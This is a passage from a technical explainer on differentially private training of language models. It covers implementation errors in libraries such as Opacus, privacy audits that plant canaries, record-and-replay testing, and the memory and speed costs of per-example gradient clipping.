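Opacus has needed several corrections for distributed training. PyTorch's *Releases* page for the library lists a fix to the scaling of gradients across devices in version 1.0.2 and one to layer-by-layer clipping in version 1.1.0. More recent release notes list fixes to ghost clipping, a faster method that finds the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient. One of these fixes was for batches processed in parts. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes how to train a model that is too large for one device.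 Each device holds a share of the parameters and adds noise only to that share, so every parameter gets one noise draw and the noise doesn't need to be divided.

Shared embeddings can cause a smaller error. Many language models use one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, so an example's gradient for that matrix is the sum of two parts, a and b, one from each use. A program that treats the two uses as separate parameters calculates the gradient's length as √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). If a and b are equal, the true length is √2 times the calculated length, so the clipped gradient can have a length of 1.41C, where C is the clipping limit. The noise is then about 29% too small. A correct program adds a and b before measuring the length, or includes the missing term, 2a·b, under the square root.

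Cebere and colleagues found similar mistakes in software for private statistics and synthetic data. One program limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then calculated its result from the original. Another ran two private computations on the same column but counted only one against the privacy budget. A third set the sensitivity of the difference between two error scores too low. Each score could change by 2, in opposite directions, so the correct sensitivity was 4. The original research code had the right value, and the developers seem to have introduced the mistake when they moved the algorithm into a new package.

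### Layers that let one text affect another

Clipping limits an example's own gradient, but batch normalisation lets that example also change the gradients of the other examples in the batch. A contributor to a PyTorch forum thread, *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP*, suggested accounting for this by raising the sensitivity from the clipping norm C to C times the batch size. The worst case is about twice that, because adding one example could reverse every other clipped gradient, changing each by 2C. With a batch of 1,000, the sensitivity would be almost 2,000C, and the noise required would overwhelm the model. The contributor also expected the privacy budget to be impractically high.

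Standard transformer language models avoid this because they use layer normalisation, which rescales each token's values without using other examples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, can bring the problem back. Some versions limit how many tokens from a batch each subnetwork can process, so a token from one text can displace a token from another and change the second text's gradient. Some also train with a penalty for uneven use of the subnetworks, calculated over the whole batch. Private training needs routing and penalties that are computed separately for each example.

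### Values that slip past clipping

Computers represent an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than C always returns false, so a program may leave a gradient unclipped if its length is NaN. One NaN then makes the whole sum NaN, and adding noise doesn't change that. Infinite values cause the same problem, because scaling an infinitely long gradient down to length C multiplies infinity by zero, which gives NaN.

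Cebere and colleagues fed values such as infinity and NaN to several privacy libraries. Opacus mishandled both, and only Google's library handled them consistently.

An unusual text can produce a NaN during training, even though the token codes that represent it are whole numbers and can't be NaN. The common 16-bit format FP16 has a maximum of 65,504, and a larger gradient becomes infinite. Ordinary training code often checks for infinite values and skips the whole update if it finds one. In private training, skipping the update would reveal something about the batch. It is safer to replace the faulty example's gradient with zeros before summing, then add noise and update the model as usual, because the example can then still change the sum by at most C.

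### Predictable noise and rounding

The guarantee assumes that nobody can predict the noise. Programs normally compute "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed. Ordinary generators are designed for speed and statistical quality and don't prevent someone from working out the sequence. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker who saw the noisy gradients could try each one, subtract the noise it produces, and check whether the result resembles real gradients.

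A cryptographically secure generator prevents this but is slower. Opacus can use one from the TorchCSPRNG package, but its developers made that package an optional dependency, according to a changelog reproduced by Safety CLI. Engineers who need a strict guarantee should therefore check that their program uses the secure generator.

Reusing a seed is risky even with a good random number generator. If a program restarts from a checkpoint and repeats its earlier noise, an observer can cancel the noise by subtracting one noisy sum from another. The same could happen within one update if several devices each held a different part of the model and generated identical noise.

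Rounding also makes the program differ from the proof. The proof uses exact real numbers, but computers can store only some of them, and those are closer together near zero. In the standard 32-bit format, numbers between ½ and 1 are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, while numbers near 0.0007 are spaced about a thousand times more closely.

Suppose a private sum is either 0 or 1 and the noisy result is about 0.0007. If the sum was 1, the noise was about −0.9993, so the result must be a multiple of 2⁻²⁴. If the sum was 0, the result may have finer digits. An observer who sees those digits knows the sum was 0, although the proof assumes that either sum could have produced any result. Mironov showed in 2012 that a similar flaw in common methods of generating Laplace noise could expose private data.

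Remedies include generating noise on a fixed grid of values and rounding the private sum to the same grid. For language models, this weakness is probably less urgent than a wrong noise scale, because an attacker would need the exact noisy sums, and users normally see only the finished model or the text it generates.

### Errors that only damage training

Some mistakes ruin the model without weakening its privacy. Imran Ahamed's *The DP-LoRA silent corruption* describes six fine-tuning runs, which used about 45 hours of GPU time in total, to train LoRA adapters. These adapters represent each change to the model as the product of two small matrices. The reported loss fell and the accountant's privacy total rose as expected, but all six models were useless. They were equally bad at all three privacy budgets, although a stricter budget should have done more damage. Ahamed compared an adapter's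 weights with their starting values and found that they had not changed.

The researcher suspected a newer version of PEFT, the library that supplied the adapters, and reported the problem to Opacus in May 2026 as issue 820. Ahamed found that every version of PEFT he tried worked on a CPU. The failure occurred on a GPU when the program attached the adapters and Opacus before moving the model there. Opacus had probably attached itself to parameters that the program later replaced. The program worked when it moved the model to the GPU, attached the adapters, switched to training mode and attached Opacus, in that order.

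Ahamed is right that the privacy guarantee held trivially, because adapters that never change can't reveal anything about the data. But noise would have changed the weights the researcher checked, so his statement that the program still added noise can't be true of those weights.

A similar mismatch can stop training with an error, which makes it easier to notice. In the forum thread *Optimizer step failing with opacus*, a user explains that the error usually occurs when a program replaces some of the model's parameters after creating the optimizer, the component that updates them. The optimizer then still works on the old parameters.

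Correctly attached adapters can also suffer from badly distributed noise. LoRA computes the change to a weight matrix as ABᵀ. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the product unchanged, but with noise E in A and F in B, the result is

(A + E)(B + F)ᵀ = ABᵀ + AFᵀ + EBᵀ + EFᵀ.

The term AFᵀ is now ten times larger, so two identical models can receive very different amounts of effective noise. In *PRISM*, Wang and Zhang call this uncontrolled noise amplification and propose a way of adding noise that doesn't depend on how the product is split. DP-SGD's guarantee holds in either case.

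Fixing a training crash can introduce a privacy error. Poisson sampling sometimes produces an empty batch, about once in 3,000 steps when the expected batch size is 8. Empty batches used to crash Opacus, until PyTorch developers fixed one cause in February 2024, and GPT-2's code can still fail on them. Ahamed recommends switching off Poisson sampling to avoid this and describes the replacement as a valid form of DP-SGD, which it can be only with an accountant designed for it. If the program goes back to shuffling and still reports the ε calculated for Poisson sampling, the model will train properly but the reported ε will be too low. A safer fix is to treat the gradient sum of an empty batch as zero, add the usual noise and count the step.

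## How can an error be detected?

A program that adds a tenth of the required noise shows no obvious sign of the error. The loss falls smoothly, and the model often scores better than a correctly trained one. The privacy accountant still reports the expected ε because it calculates ε from the settings, not from the noise actually added. Ordinary software tests usually miss the error too, since they compare an output with a known right answer, and a noisy gradient has none. Differential privacy concerns how often each outcome occurs with and without a given text in the training data, so a useful test has to run the program both ways and compare those frequencies.

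### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit makes this comparison by attacking the system. In the simplest version, the auditor trains many models, half of them with a chosen target text in the data and half without. An attacker then examines each model and flags those that seem to have trained on the target. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the target that the attacker flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among the models trained without it. "The attacker flags this model" is a set of possible outcomes, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it directly:

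TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose the attacker flags 30% of the models trained with the target and 1% of the others. If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 30, so ε is at least about 3.4 and a stated ε of 2 would be false.

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, which gives a second bound from the models that the attacker did not flag. The attacker did not flag 99% of the models trained without the target and 70% of those trained with it, so the second bound is only ln(0.99/0.70), or 0.35. Auditors therefore look for attacks that seldom raise false alarms, even if they miss most true cases.

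Measuring a rare false alarm takes many models. To allow for chance, auditors such as Annamalai and colleagues replace the observed rates with the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. For observed rates of 30% and 1%, exact confidence limits give these results:

| Models trained on each dataset | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower bound on ε (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
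| 100 | 21.2% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 29.1% | 1.2% | 3.2 |

Demonstrating a large ε requires training especially many models. With this method, even an attacker who never made a mistake would need about 11,000 models trained on each dataset to show that ε is at least 8.

### A published guarantee that failed

Tramèr and colleagues used this procedure to audit Backpropagation Clipping, training 100,000 models with a planted digit and 100,000 without it. If the published ε of 0.21 were correct, the TPR would be at most about 1.23 times the FPR. They flagged a model if its loss on the digit was below 2.64. This caught 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it, so the TPR was 28 times the FPR. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was at least 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

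They had chosen the digit in a preliminary round, by mislabelling 25 test images in turn and training 1,000 models on each version of the data. They used another 2,000 models to set the loss threshold. They left all of these models out of the final result, because including them would have exaggerated the leak.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, rather than 200,000, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one GPU. Checking the length of the batch's gradient would have exposed this particular mistake with even less computation. If one example can change that gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of 4,096 can't be longer than 4,096s, but the original code produced longer gradients.

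An audit can refute a differential privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack, while an audit tries only a few of each. The published ε would still have been false if the chosen digit had leaked nothing.

### Many planted examples in one run

Training a thousand language models to check one is rarely affordable. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, a 2023 paper, introduced a method that plants many targets in a single run. Auditors call such planted examples canaries. The procedure is:

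1. Write, say, 1,000 canaries and choose at random which ones to put in the training data.
2. Train one model.
3. Score each canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it, for instance by how low its loss is.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, for example, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being correct. If the auditor guesses correctly more often than this limit and luck can explain, ε must be larger than 1.

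The number of guesses limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can prove. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 100 guesses and calculated that a perfect score would prove only that ε is at least 2.99, with 99% confidence. At that ε, the chance of guessing all 100 correctly is about one in a hundred. Their audit of models with a stated ε of 4 therefore could not have refuted the claim at that confidence, even if the program had added no noise. Guessing all 1,000 canaries correctly would raise the limit to about 5.3, but an auditor who has to guess the doubtful cases will get some wrong.

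How well an audit works also depends on what the auditor can see. A black-box auditor sees only the finished model or its outputs, while a white-box auditor sees every noisy gradient, which is the access the privacy proof assumes an attacker has. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports nearly exact estimates of the privacy loss on standard benchmarks, with about twice the usual computation. Its method works with Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy.

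Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, compared three white-box audits that each need only one run. They trained an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, first correctly and then with three deliberate errors, with a stated ε of 8 every time. The middle audit in the table refines the 2023 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

| Program | True ε | 2023 method | Mahloujifar's refinement | Agrawal and colleagues |
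|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate accounted for | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error only when its lower bound on ε exceeds 8. The 2023 method detected none of the three errors, the refinement detected two, and the newest method detected all three.

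The older methods turn each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. Agrawal and colleagues use the scores themselves. For each canary, they add up how far the noisy gradients point in that canary's direction over the whole run. These sums are close to normally distributed, so they fit one normal curve to the canaries in the data and another to those left out, then calculate the smallest ε consistent with the two curves. The extra precision depends on the sums being close to normal. The errors they deliberately introduced shifted or stretched the curves but left them close to normal, and an error that changed the shape could make the result unreliable.

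An audit also can't find errors in parts of the program it doesn't test. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier audits of DP-SGD examined the noisy sum of gradients before the program divided it, so those audits couldn't have found the leak in Opacus's divisor.

### How close audits of language models come

The best lower bounds for language models are much further from the stated ε than the image classifier's 6.7 out of 8. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with a stated ε of 4. Their auditor could see only the finished model's token probabilities. The highest lower bound was 1.01 at 99% confidence, and the average across four combinations of dataset and training method was 0.77.

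Even that took a special kind of canary, a string of random tokens followed by a single token that the auditors had added to the vocabulary. Nothing else in the data affects how a model predicts such a token, so a model trained on the canary behaves very differently from one that wasn't. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) had used a similar method with Google's Gemma 2, choosing tokens from the existing vocabulary that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. When Panda and colleagues ended their canaries with an ordinary random token instead, the lower bound was zero.

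The experimental conditions also made auditing easier than it would be in pretraining. The model saw each canary about 100 times. The audit gave a bound of zero when the model trained for only ten steps and saw each canary about once. It also gave zero when the model learned to predict the whole sequence, as in pretraining, instead of only the final token. Lowering the sampling rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the bound from 0.66 to 0.24. VaultGemma's sampling rate was about 0.00004, so this kind of audit would probably reveal very little about it.

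A low ε from an audit can mean strong privacy or a weak attack. Panda and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B trained without noise, which has no finite ε. Their best canaries gave a TPR of 49.6% at an FPR of 1%, which the audit formula converts to an ε of only about 3.9. Ordinary random canaries gave a TPR of 4.2%, which would suggest an ε of about 1.4.

Audits have become stronger mainly through better canaries. For image classifiers, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) raised some lower bounds several-fold by optimising the planted images, though the gains were unreliable at ε = 1. Text is harder to optimise in this way. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemma 3 write canaries in the form of internal emails from an energy company, to resemble the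 Enron emails they were training on. They raised the sampling temperature so that Gemma chose unlikely words more often. The resulting emails were odd enough to have a detectable effect, but close enough to normal language for a small adapter to learn. Completely random tokens often worked less well because the adapter couldn't memorise them.

In one test, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was fine-tuned with a noise multiplier of only 1/256, and leakage was measured as μ, the Gaussian DP parameter. At a μ of 1.35, an attacker can catch 75% of the canaries in the training data while wrongly flagging 25% of those left out. Only the new canaries gave a μ above that level, so an auditor using any of the older kinds would not have detected this much leakage.

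The theoretical limit on μ for that run was about 13,000, or 572 if each example took part in five steps. With 3,000 canaries in the data and 3,000 left out, the measured μ could not exceed 7.17, so we can infer little about the true leakage from the gap between the measured value and the limit. But the tiny amount of noise did seem to help. At an earlier point in training, clipping with this noise left a much weaker signal than clipping alone.

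Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text, which some organisations release instead of a model. They generated 100,000 emails from a model fine-tuned without privacy, fine-tuned a second model on those emails, and tested the second model for the original canaries. It had picked up traces of them and could complete some. The synthetic text therefore still leaked information about the canaries, though considerably less than the first model did.

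All these methods require the auditor to plant canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) audits existing models by using random strings that occur naturally in training data, such as cryptographic hashes and SSH keys. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format for comparison, so the audit needs no retraining.

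For now, a black-box audit of a language model can find large errors but is likely to miss moderate ones. If the stated ε is 4 and an audit of a correct program gives a lower bound of about 1, a mistake that doubles the true ε will probably go unnoticed.

### Recording a program and replaying it

Cebere and colleagues avoid the need for a strong attack by looking inside the program. A private program should use the data only through a few noise-adding functions. Once the outputs of those functions are fixed, everything else should run identically on neighbouring datasets. Their tool, Re:cord-play, checks this in five steps:

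1. The engineer marks each noise-adding function and specifies which argument holds the data and which holds the declared sensitivity.
2. The program runs on a small dataset D. At every marked call, the tool records the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random number generator.
3. The program runs again on a neighbouring dataset D′. At every marked call, the tool records the new input but returns the old output, and resets the random number generator to its recorded state.
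4. The tool checks that both runs made the same calls in the same order, with the same settings.
5. For each call, it measures the distance between the two inputs and compares it with the declared sensitivity.

In the paper's example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise suitable for a sensitivity of 1. With three records the noise function receives 6, and with four it receives 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the assumed sensitivity, so the test fails and identifies the faulty call. Two short runs are enough because the tool compares these values before noise hides the difference.

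Step 4 finds leaks unrelated to the amount of noise. MOSTLY AI's synthetic-data engine ran one of its private calculations only if some sequence in the data had a length other than one, so anyone who could see which calculations had run would learn whether such a sequence existed. Engineers can also mark ordinary values that should never depend on private data. This check exposed a flaw in a classifier in IBM's Diffprivlib. The classifier took its list of possible labels from the training data, so one person with a rare label could change the list.

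Steps 1 to 5 assume that the noise-adding functions are correct. If engineers doubt that one of them is, an extended version of the tool runs that function many times on its two recorded inputs, estimates its privacy loss from the outputs and combines this estimate with the losses of the other functions. Repeating one function takes much less computation than repeating the whole program.

The audit of 12 libraries found 13 violations, but none in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP, Google's clustering algorithm, or the two OpenDP synthetic-data algorithms the auditors tested. The auditors stopped at the first defect in each implementation, so the count can't be used to rank the libraries, and more defects may remain.

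The paper's summary table marks only 12 problems rather than the total of 13, and one of the 12 doesn't weaken privacy. The accountant in SmartNoise SQL used 1/δ where the formula needs ln(1/δ), so it reported a larger privacy loss than necessary. The tool found this error because its own estimate was far below the reported figure.

When Re:cord-play reports a problem, the program has a specific structural fault. A clean result covers only the datasets and code paths that the engineers tried. The tool needs full control of the randomness and doesn't yet support programs that run on many machines, so engineers training a large language model would have to test a small version of their code. It can also miss errors outside the individual calls. For example, a program that shuffles its data but reports the ε for Poisson sampling could pass the comparison in step 5, because one text still changes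 each sum by no more than the clipping norm.

### Proving that a program is private

Formal verification aims to rule out errors for every possible dataset. Engineers write the program in a language whose rules track how far each value can change between neighbouring datasets, and the verifier accepts the program only if it can prove the privacy guarantee from those rules. Cebere and colleagues say few practitioners use these languages, because they are hard to learn and don't fit easily with existing Python or C++ code. The proof also depends on its assumptions, so one that treats numbers as exact doesn't cover leaks from rounding.

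Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics offer a more practical compromise, known as correctness by construction. They provide a limited set of vetted operations and calculate the sensitivity and noise for any combination of them. As long as all the data processing happens inside the library, an engineer can't forget to clip a value or declare the wrong sensitivity. Cebere and colleagues recommend this approach wherever possible, but adopting it in an existing system can mean rewriting much of the code.

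| Method | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | The stated ε is false, at the chosen level of confidence | These attacks on these targets did not refute it |
| Record and replay | A particular part of the program breaks its own rules | The tested runs followed the rules |
| Library correct by construction | The engineer has combined operations in a way the library can't justify | The guarantee holds if the library is correct and handles all the private data |
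| Formal verification | The verifier found no proof, though the program may still be private | The guarantee holds for every dataset, under the proof's assumptions |

None of these methods lets an outsider confirm which program a company ran. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it followed a stated algorithm without revealing the data, but the proof doesn't test whether the algorithm is private. For example, a company could prove that it had run ADePT exactly as published, even though the published sensitivity calculation is wrong.

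## Why is each private training step slower and more demanding of memory?

Clipping needs the length of each example's gradient, which ordinary training never computes. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, every token in the batch contributes to the gradient of each matrix. Ordinary training stacks the tokens of all the examples together, so one matrix multiplication computes their contributions and adds them up without producing a separate gradient for each example.

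In DP-SGD, the factor that scales an example's gradient depends on the gradient's length across all layers, so the program can't compute it until the backward pass has finished.

The simplest method is to store every example's gradient until it can be clipped. A gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, each gradient for a billion-parameter model takes 2 GB. Ordinary training needs room for only one such gradient, whatever the batch size. With 32 examples, the stored gradients alone take 64 GB, most of the 80 GB on a large A100 GPU. Storing them for VaultGemma's expected batch of 517,989 examples would take about a petabyte.

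Programs therefore split the logical batch, which is all the examples used for one update, into physical batches that fit on the hardware. They clip and sum the examples' gradients in each physical batch, then add the sums. VaultGemma trained on 2,048 chips that each processed four examples at a time, 64 times per update, for up to 524,288 examples. Splitting the batch doesn't change the update, but very small physical batches leave much of a chip idle.

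### Methods that compute the same update

The methods in this group produce the same clipped sum as storing every gradient, apart from rounding, so the usual privacy accounting applies and they don't affect accuracy.

Running a separate backward pass for each example needs almost no extra memory, but it is very slow. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a thousandfold slowdown for a recurrent network with about 600,000 parameters in TensorFlow Privacy, an early Google library.

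**Vectorisation and compilation.** JAX can turn a function that computes one example's gradient into one that computes many in parallel, and its compiler then optimises the whole calculation for the chip. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's private-training library, which uses both techniques to process a group of examples in parallel and loops over the groups. The engineer chooses the group size. Memory use still grows with group size, but the method works for any type of layer without special code for each one.

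Jaewoo Lee and Daniel Kifer developed fast gradient clipping, which uses two backward passes to avoid storing whole gradients for each example. The first pass forms the per-example gradients for one layer, records their lengths and discards them before moving to the next layer. The program adds each example's squared lengths across layers to get the squared length of its whole gradient, which determines its clipping factor. It then multiplies each example's loss by that factor and runs an ordinary backward pass on the total. The gradient of c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + … is c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …, where c is an example's clipping factor, L its loss and g its gradient, so this second pass produces the clipped sum.

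Storing a separate gradient for each example can take too much memory even for one layer. GPT-2's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, has about 39 million weights, and its gradients for ten examples take about 1.5 GB. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes ghost clipping, which finds the length of each example's gradient for a linear layer without forming the gradient itself.

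Take one example with T tokens. Let a_t be the layer's input at token t, a vector of d numbers. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token, a vector of p numbers. Training computes both anyway. The example's gradient for the weights is the p × d matrix

M = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ.

Its squared length is the sum of its squared entries. Writing out each square gives a sum over pairs of tokens, s and t, in which the inputs and the output gradients separate:

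‖M‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t).

The program needs only the inner products between tokens, which fill two T × T tables.

Suppose an example has two tokens, with inputs (1, 2) and (0, 1) and output gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1). Each token paired with itself adds 5 to the squared length of the example's gradient. The two tokens' inputs have a dot product of 2, as do their output gradients, so pairing the tokens with each other adds 2 × 2 = 4, counted twice. The total is 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. The full gradient is a matrix with entries 1, 4, 0 and 1, whose squares also add up to 18. A program that left out the pairs of different tokens would get 10 and clip too little.

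PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* explains the simpler case of one input vector per example, where the squared length is ‖a‖²‖g‖². Applying that formula to each token of a text and adding the results would cause this error.

### When ghost clipping loses its advantage

The two tables hold 2T² numbers per example, while the gradient itself holds pd. Ghost clipping therefore saves memory only if 2T² is less than pd. By Bu and colleagues' operation counts, it also takes more arithmetic than forming the gradient once T exceeds pd/(p + d), which happens at a shorter length. For three layer sizes in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the limits are:

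| Layer shape | Weights | Less arithmetic below | Less memory below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 512 | 1.0 million | 410 tokens | 724 tokens |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 4.2 million | 1,024 tokens | 1,448 tokens |
| 8,192 × 2,048 | 16.8 million | 1,638 tokens | 2,896 tokens |

Ghost clipping suits sentences and short documents. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the two tables would take 40 GB per layer at two bytes per number, while the gradient of the largest layer here would take 34 MB. Hybrid programs use whichever method needs less memory for each layer.

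### Removing the second backward pass

Ghost clipping's second backward pass repeats much of the first. Bu and colleagues' book-keeping method avoids this repetition by saving the output gradients g_t from the first pass. After computing the clipping factors, it multiplies each example's saved gradients by that example's factor and computes the weight gradients directly. It also skips the unclipped weight gradients, which ghost clipping computes in its first pass and never uses.

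The table lists the number of arithmetic operations per weight and token. The forward pass, the output gradients and the weight gradients each take two operations. B is the physical batch size.

| Method | Operations | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 | None |
| Storing every gradient | 8 | Bpd for every layer at once |
| Fast gradient clipping | 10 | Bpd for one layer at a time |
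| Ghost clipping | 10, plus the inner products | 2BT² |
| Book-keeping | 6, plus the inner products | 2BT², plus the saved output gradients |

Bu and colleagues' summary lists 8 operations for fast gradient clipping, but the operations they itemize for it add up to 10. For Llama's largest layer, the inner products add 1.25 operations at 1,024 tokens and 5 at 4,096.

Bu and colleagues tested book-keeping with GPT-2 large on one A100. It reached 83% of the speed of ordinary training, compared with the 97% expected from operation counts. They attribute the gap mainly to the way PyTorch lets outside code intervene in the backward pass. The test used restaurant descriptions of around 100 tokens, a length that favours the method.

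### Shortcuts that change the algorithm

Other methods are faster because they compute something different from standard DP-SGD. They can be just as private, but some need different privacy accounting and some reduce accuracy.

**Clipping by layer or group.** If each layer has its own clipping norm, the program can clip a layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass computes them, without a second pass or the norm of the whole gradient. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in tests on one GPU, training GPT-2 this way used about as much memory as ordinary training and was less than 15% slower.

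The drawback of clipping each layer separately is that it further changes the gradient's direction. Suppose an example's gradient has length 3 in one layer and 0.3 in another. Clipping the whole gradient to length 1 keeps the ratio at ten to one. Clipping each layer to 0.7 gives lengths of 0.7 and 0.3, so the ratio falls to 2.3 to one. In experiments by He and colleagues, fixed limits for each layer lowered accuracy on a sentiment test from 91.0% to 89.4% at ε = 3. *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (2023) describes a more general trade-off, in which dividing the gradient into more groups saves memory but tends to reduce accuracy.

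Adaptive limits mostly solve the accuracy problem. He et al. used 1–10% of the privacy budget to track the typical gradient length in each layer, adjusted the limits to match, and got about the same accuracy as with standard clipping. The privacy accounting has to include this tracking, and mistakes have occurred in practice. PyTorch's release notes for Opacus 1.6.0 list a correction to the ε and noise calculations for adaptive clipping.

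The noise must also be scaled to one example's combined effect on all layers. If K layers each have a clipping limit of C, one example can change the full gradient by up to C√K. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast version of per-layer clipping, and its pseudocode adds noise with standard deviation σC to each layer. The privacy accountant must then use σ/√K as the noise multiplier. With 100 layers, using σ instead would overstate the noise multiplier tenfold.

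For long texts, *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradient's length instead of computing it. The method multiplies the output gradients by a random matrix that reduces the p numbers for each token to 32, then measures the length of the much smaller gradient that results. The extra memory grows in proportion to T instead of T².

An estimate that is too low leaves an example with more influence than C allows. In the worst case, the estimated squared length has a standard deviation of 25%, so low estimates are common. Ullah and colleagues therefore needed a new privacy analysis that averages over the possible errors. In one of their tests, at ε = 0.7, this analysis raised the noise multiplier from 4.07 to 4.35.

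They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 4,096 tokens. At ε = 2 and ε = 9, results on classification, summarisation and question answering were close to those with exact clipping. They measured a 15–40% drop in peak memory, but only for individual linear layers, not for a full training run.

Training only small low-rank adapters avoids most of the extra memory, because the frozen main model needs no per-example gradients. For Llama 3 8B, an adapter setup with 6.8 million trainable parameters needs 27 MB of gradients per example at four bytes per number, compared with 32 GB for the whole model. DP-SGD's privacy accounting stays the same, but the choice of which parameters to train can affect accuracy.

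Ghost clipping helps little here. A rank-16 adapter on a layer of width 4,096 has about 65,000 weights in each matrix, so the inner-product tables take more memory than the gradient once a text exceeds 181 tokens.

**Training without backpropagation.** Zeroth-order training estimates how the loss changes by trying small random changes to the model. The private version works like this:

1. Draw a random direction z, with one number per parameter, without looking at the data.
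2. Move the parameters a short way along z, then the same distance the opposite way, and measure each example's loss at both points.
3. Divide each example's difference in loss by the distance between the points, and clip the result to between −C and C.
4. Sum the clipped values and add noise to the sum.
5. Move the parameters along z by an amount that depends on the noisy sum.

Each example contributes one number instead of a billion, so clipping takes almost no memory. The program runs only forward passes, so it doesn't store the intermediate values that a backward pass uses. Adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most C, so the standard accounting applies. Laplace noise would also be safe, because the L1 and L2 norms of a single number are equal and the mistake in ADePT's proof can't occur.

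However, each step measures the slope in only one direction out of perhaps billions, so training usually needs many more steps, and each one uses some of the privacy budget. The method is better suited to fine-tuning a good pretrained model on limited hardware than to training one from scratch.

**Lower precision.** Using 16-bit numbers saves time and memory in private training, as it does in ordinary training. PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus* reports that when fine-tuning adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model, training in BF16, a 16-bit format, processed 3.4 times as many examples per second as training in 32-bit. Mixed precision, which keeps the stored weights in 32 bits, processed only 1.1 times as many.

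Using only the 16-bit format BF16 reduced accuracy when PyTorch's developers privately trained the last few layers of BERT, an older language model, but not when they trained without privacy. Mixed precision restored the accuracy, and adapters lost none with either method. Implementation mistakes can also cause poor results that seem to come from privacy. Li and colleagues traced another paper's poor results for full private fine-tuning to a bug in its mixed-precision code.

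### Measured speed and memory

These tests from recent papers and Opacus documentation compare private and ordinary training in the same framework, on the same hardware. In the GPT-2 and Llama rows, the number of examples per device is also the same.

| Model and hardware | Examples per device | Method | Speed | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, A100 80 GB | 1 | Opacus, stored gradients | 43% | 161% |
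| | 1 | Ghost clipping | 46% | 88% |
| | 1 | Book-keeping | 69% | 110% |
| | 1 | FlashDP | 88% | 100% |
| Transformer, about 100 million parameters, RTX 3060 12 GB | Fastest size for each | JAX-Privacy | 62% | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B with adapters, eight A100 80 GB | 4 | Opacus, stored gradients | 96% | Not reported |
| | 4 | Ghost clipping | 63% | Not reported |

The GPT-2 figures come from Wang and colleagues' *FlashDP* tests, which used sequences of 1,024 tokens. Every method in those tests clipped by layer, so the figures don't describe standard DP-SGD. FlashDP is faster because it computes, measures and clips blocks of the gradient in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, which avoids repeated transfers to and from the main memory. It reached 90% of the speed of ordinary training with Llama 13B split over four A100s.

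The Llama 3 figures come from PyTorch's tests with sequences of 512 tokens. Ghost clipping was much slower than storing the gradients because the adapter gradients were small and its second backward pass still had to go through the whole model.

### Why the quoted overheads differ so much

Bu and colleagues list slowdowns of 2 to 1,000 times in earlier work. Many of the differences between these figures come from how researchers set up the comparison.

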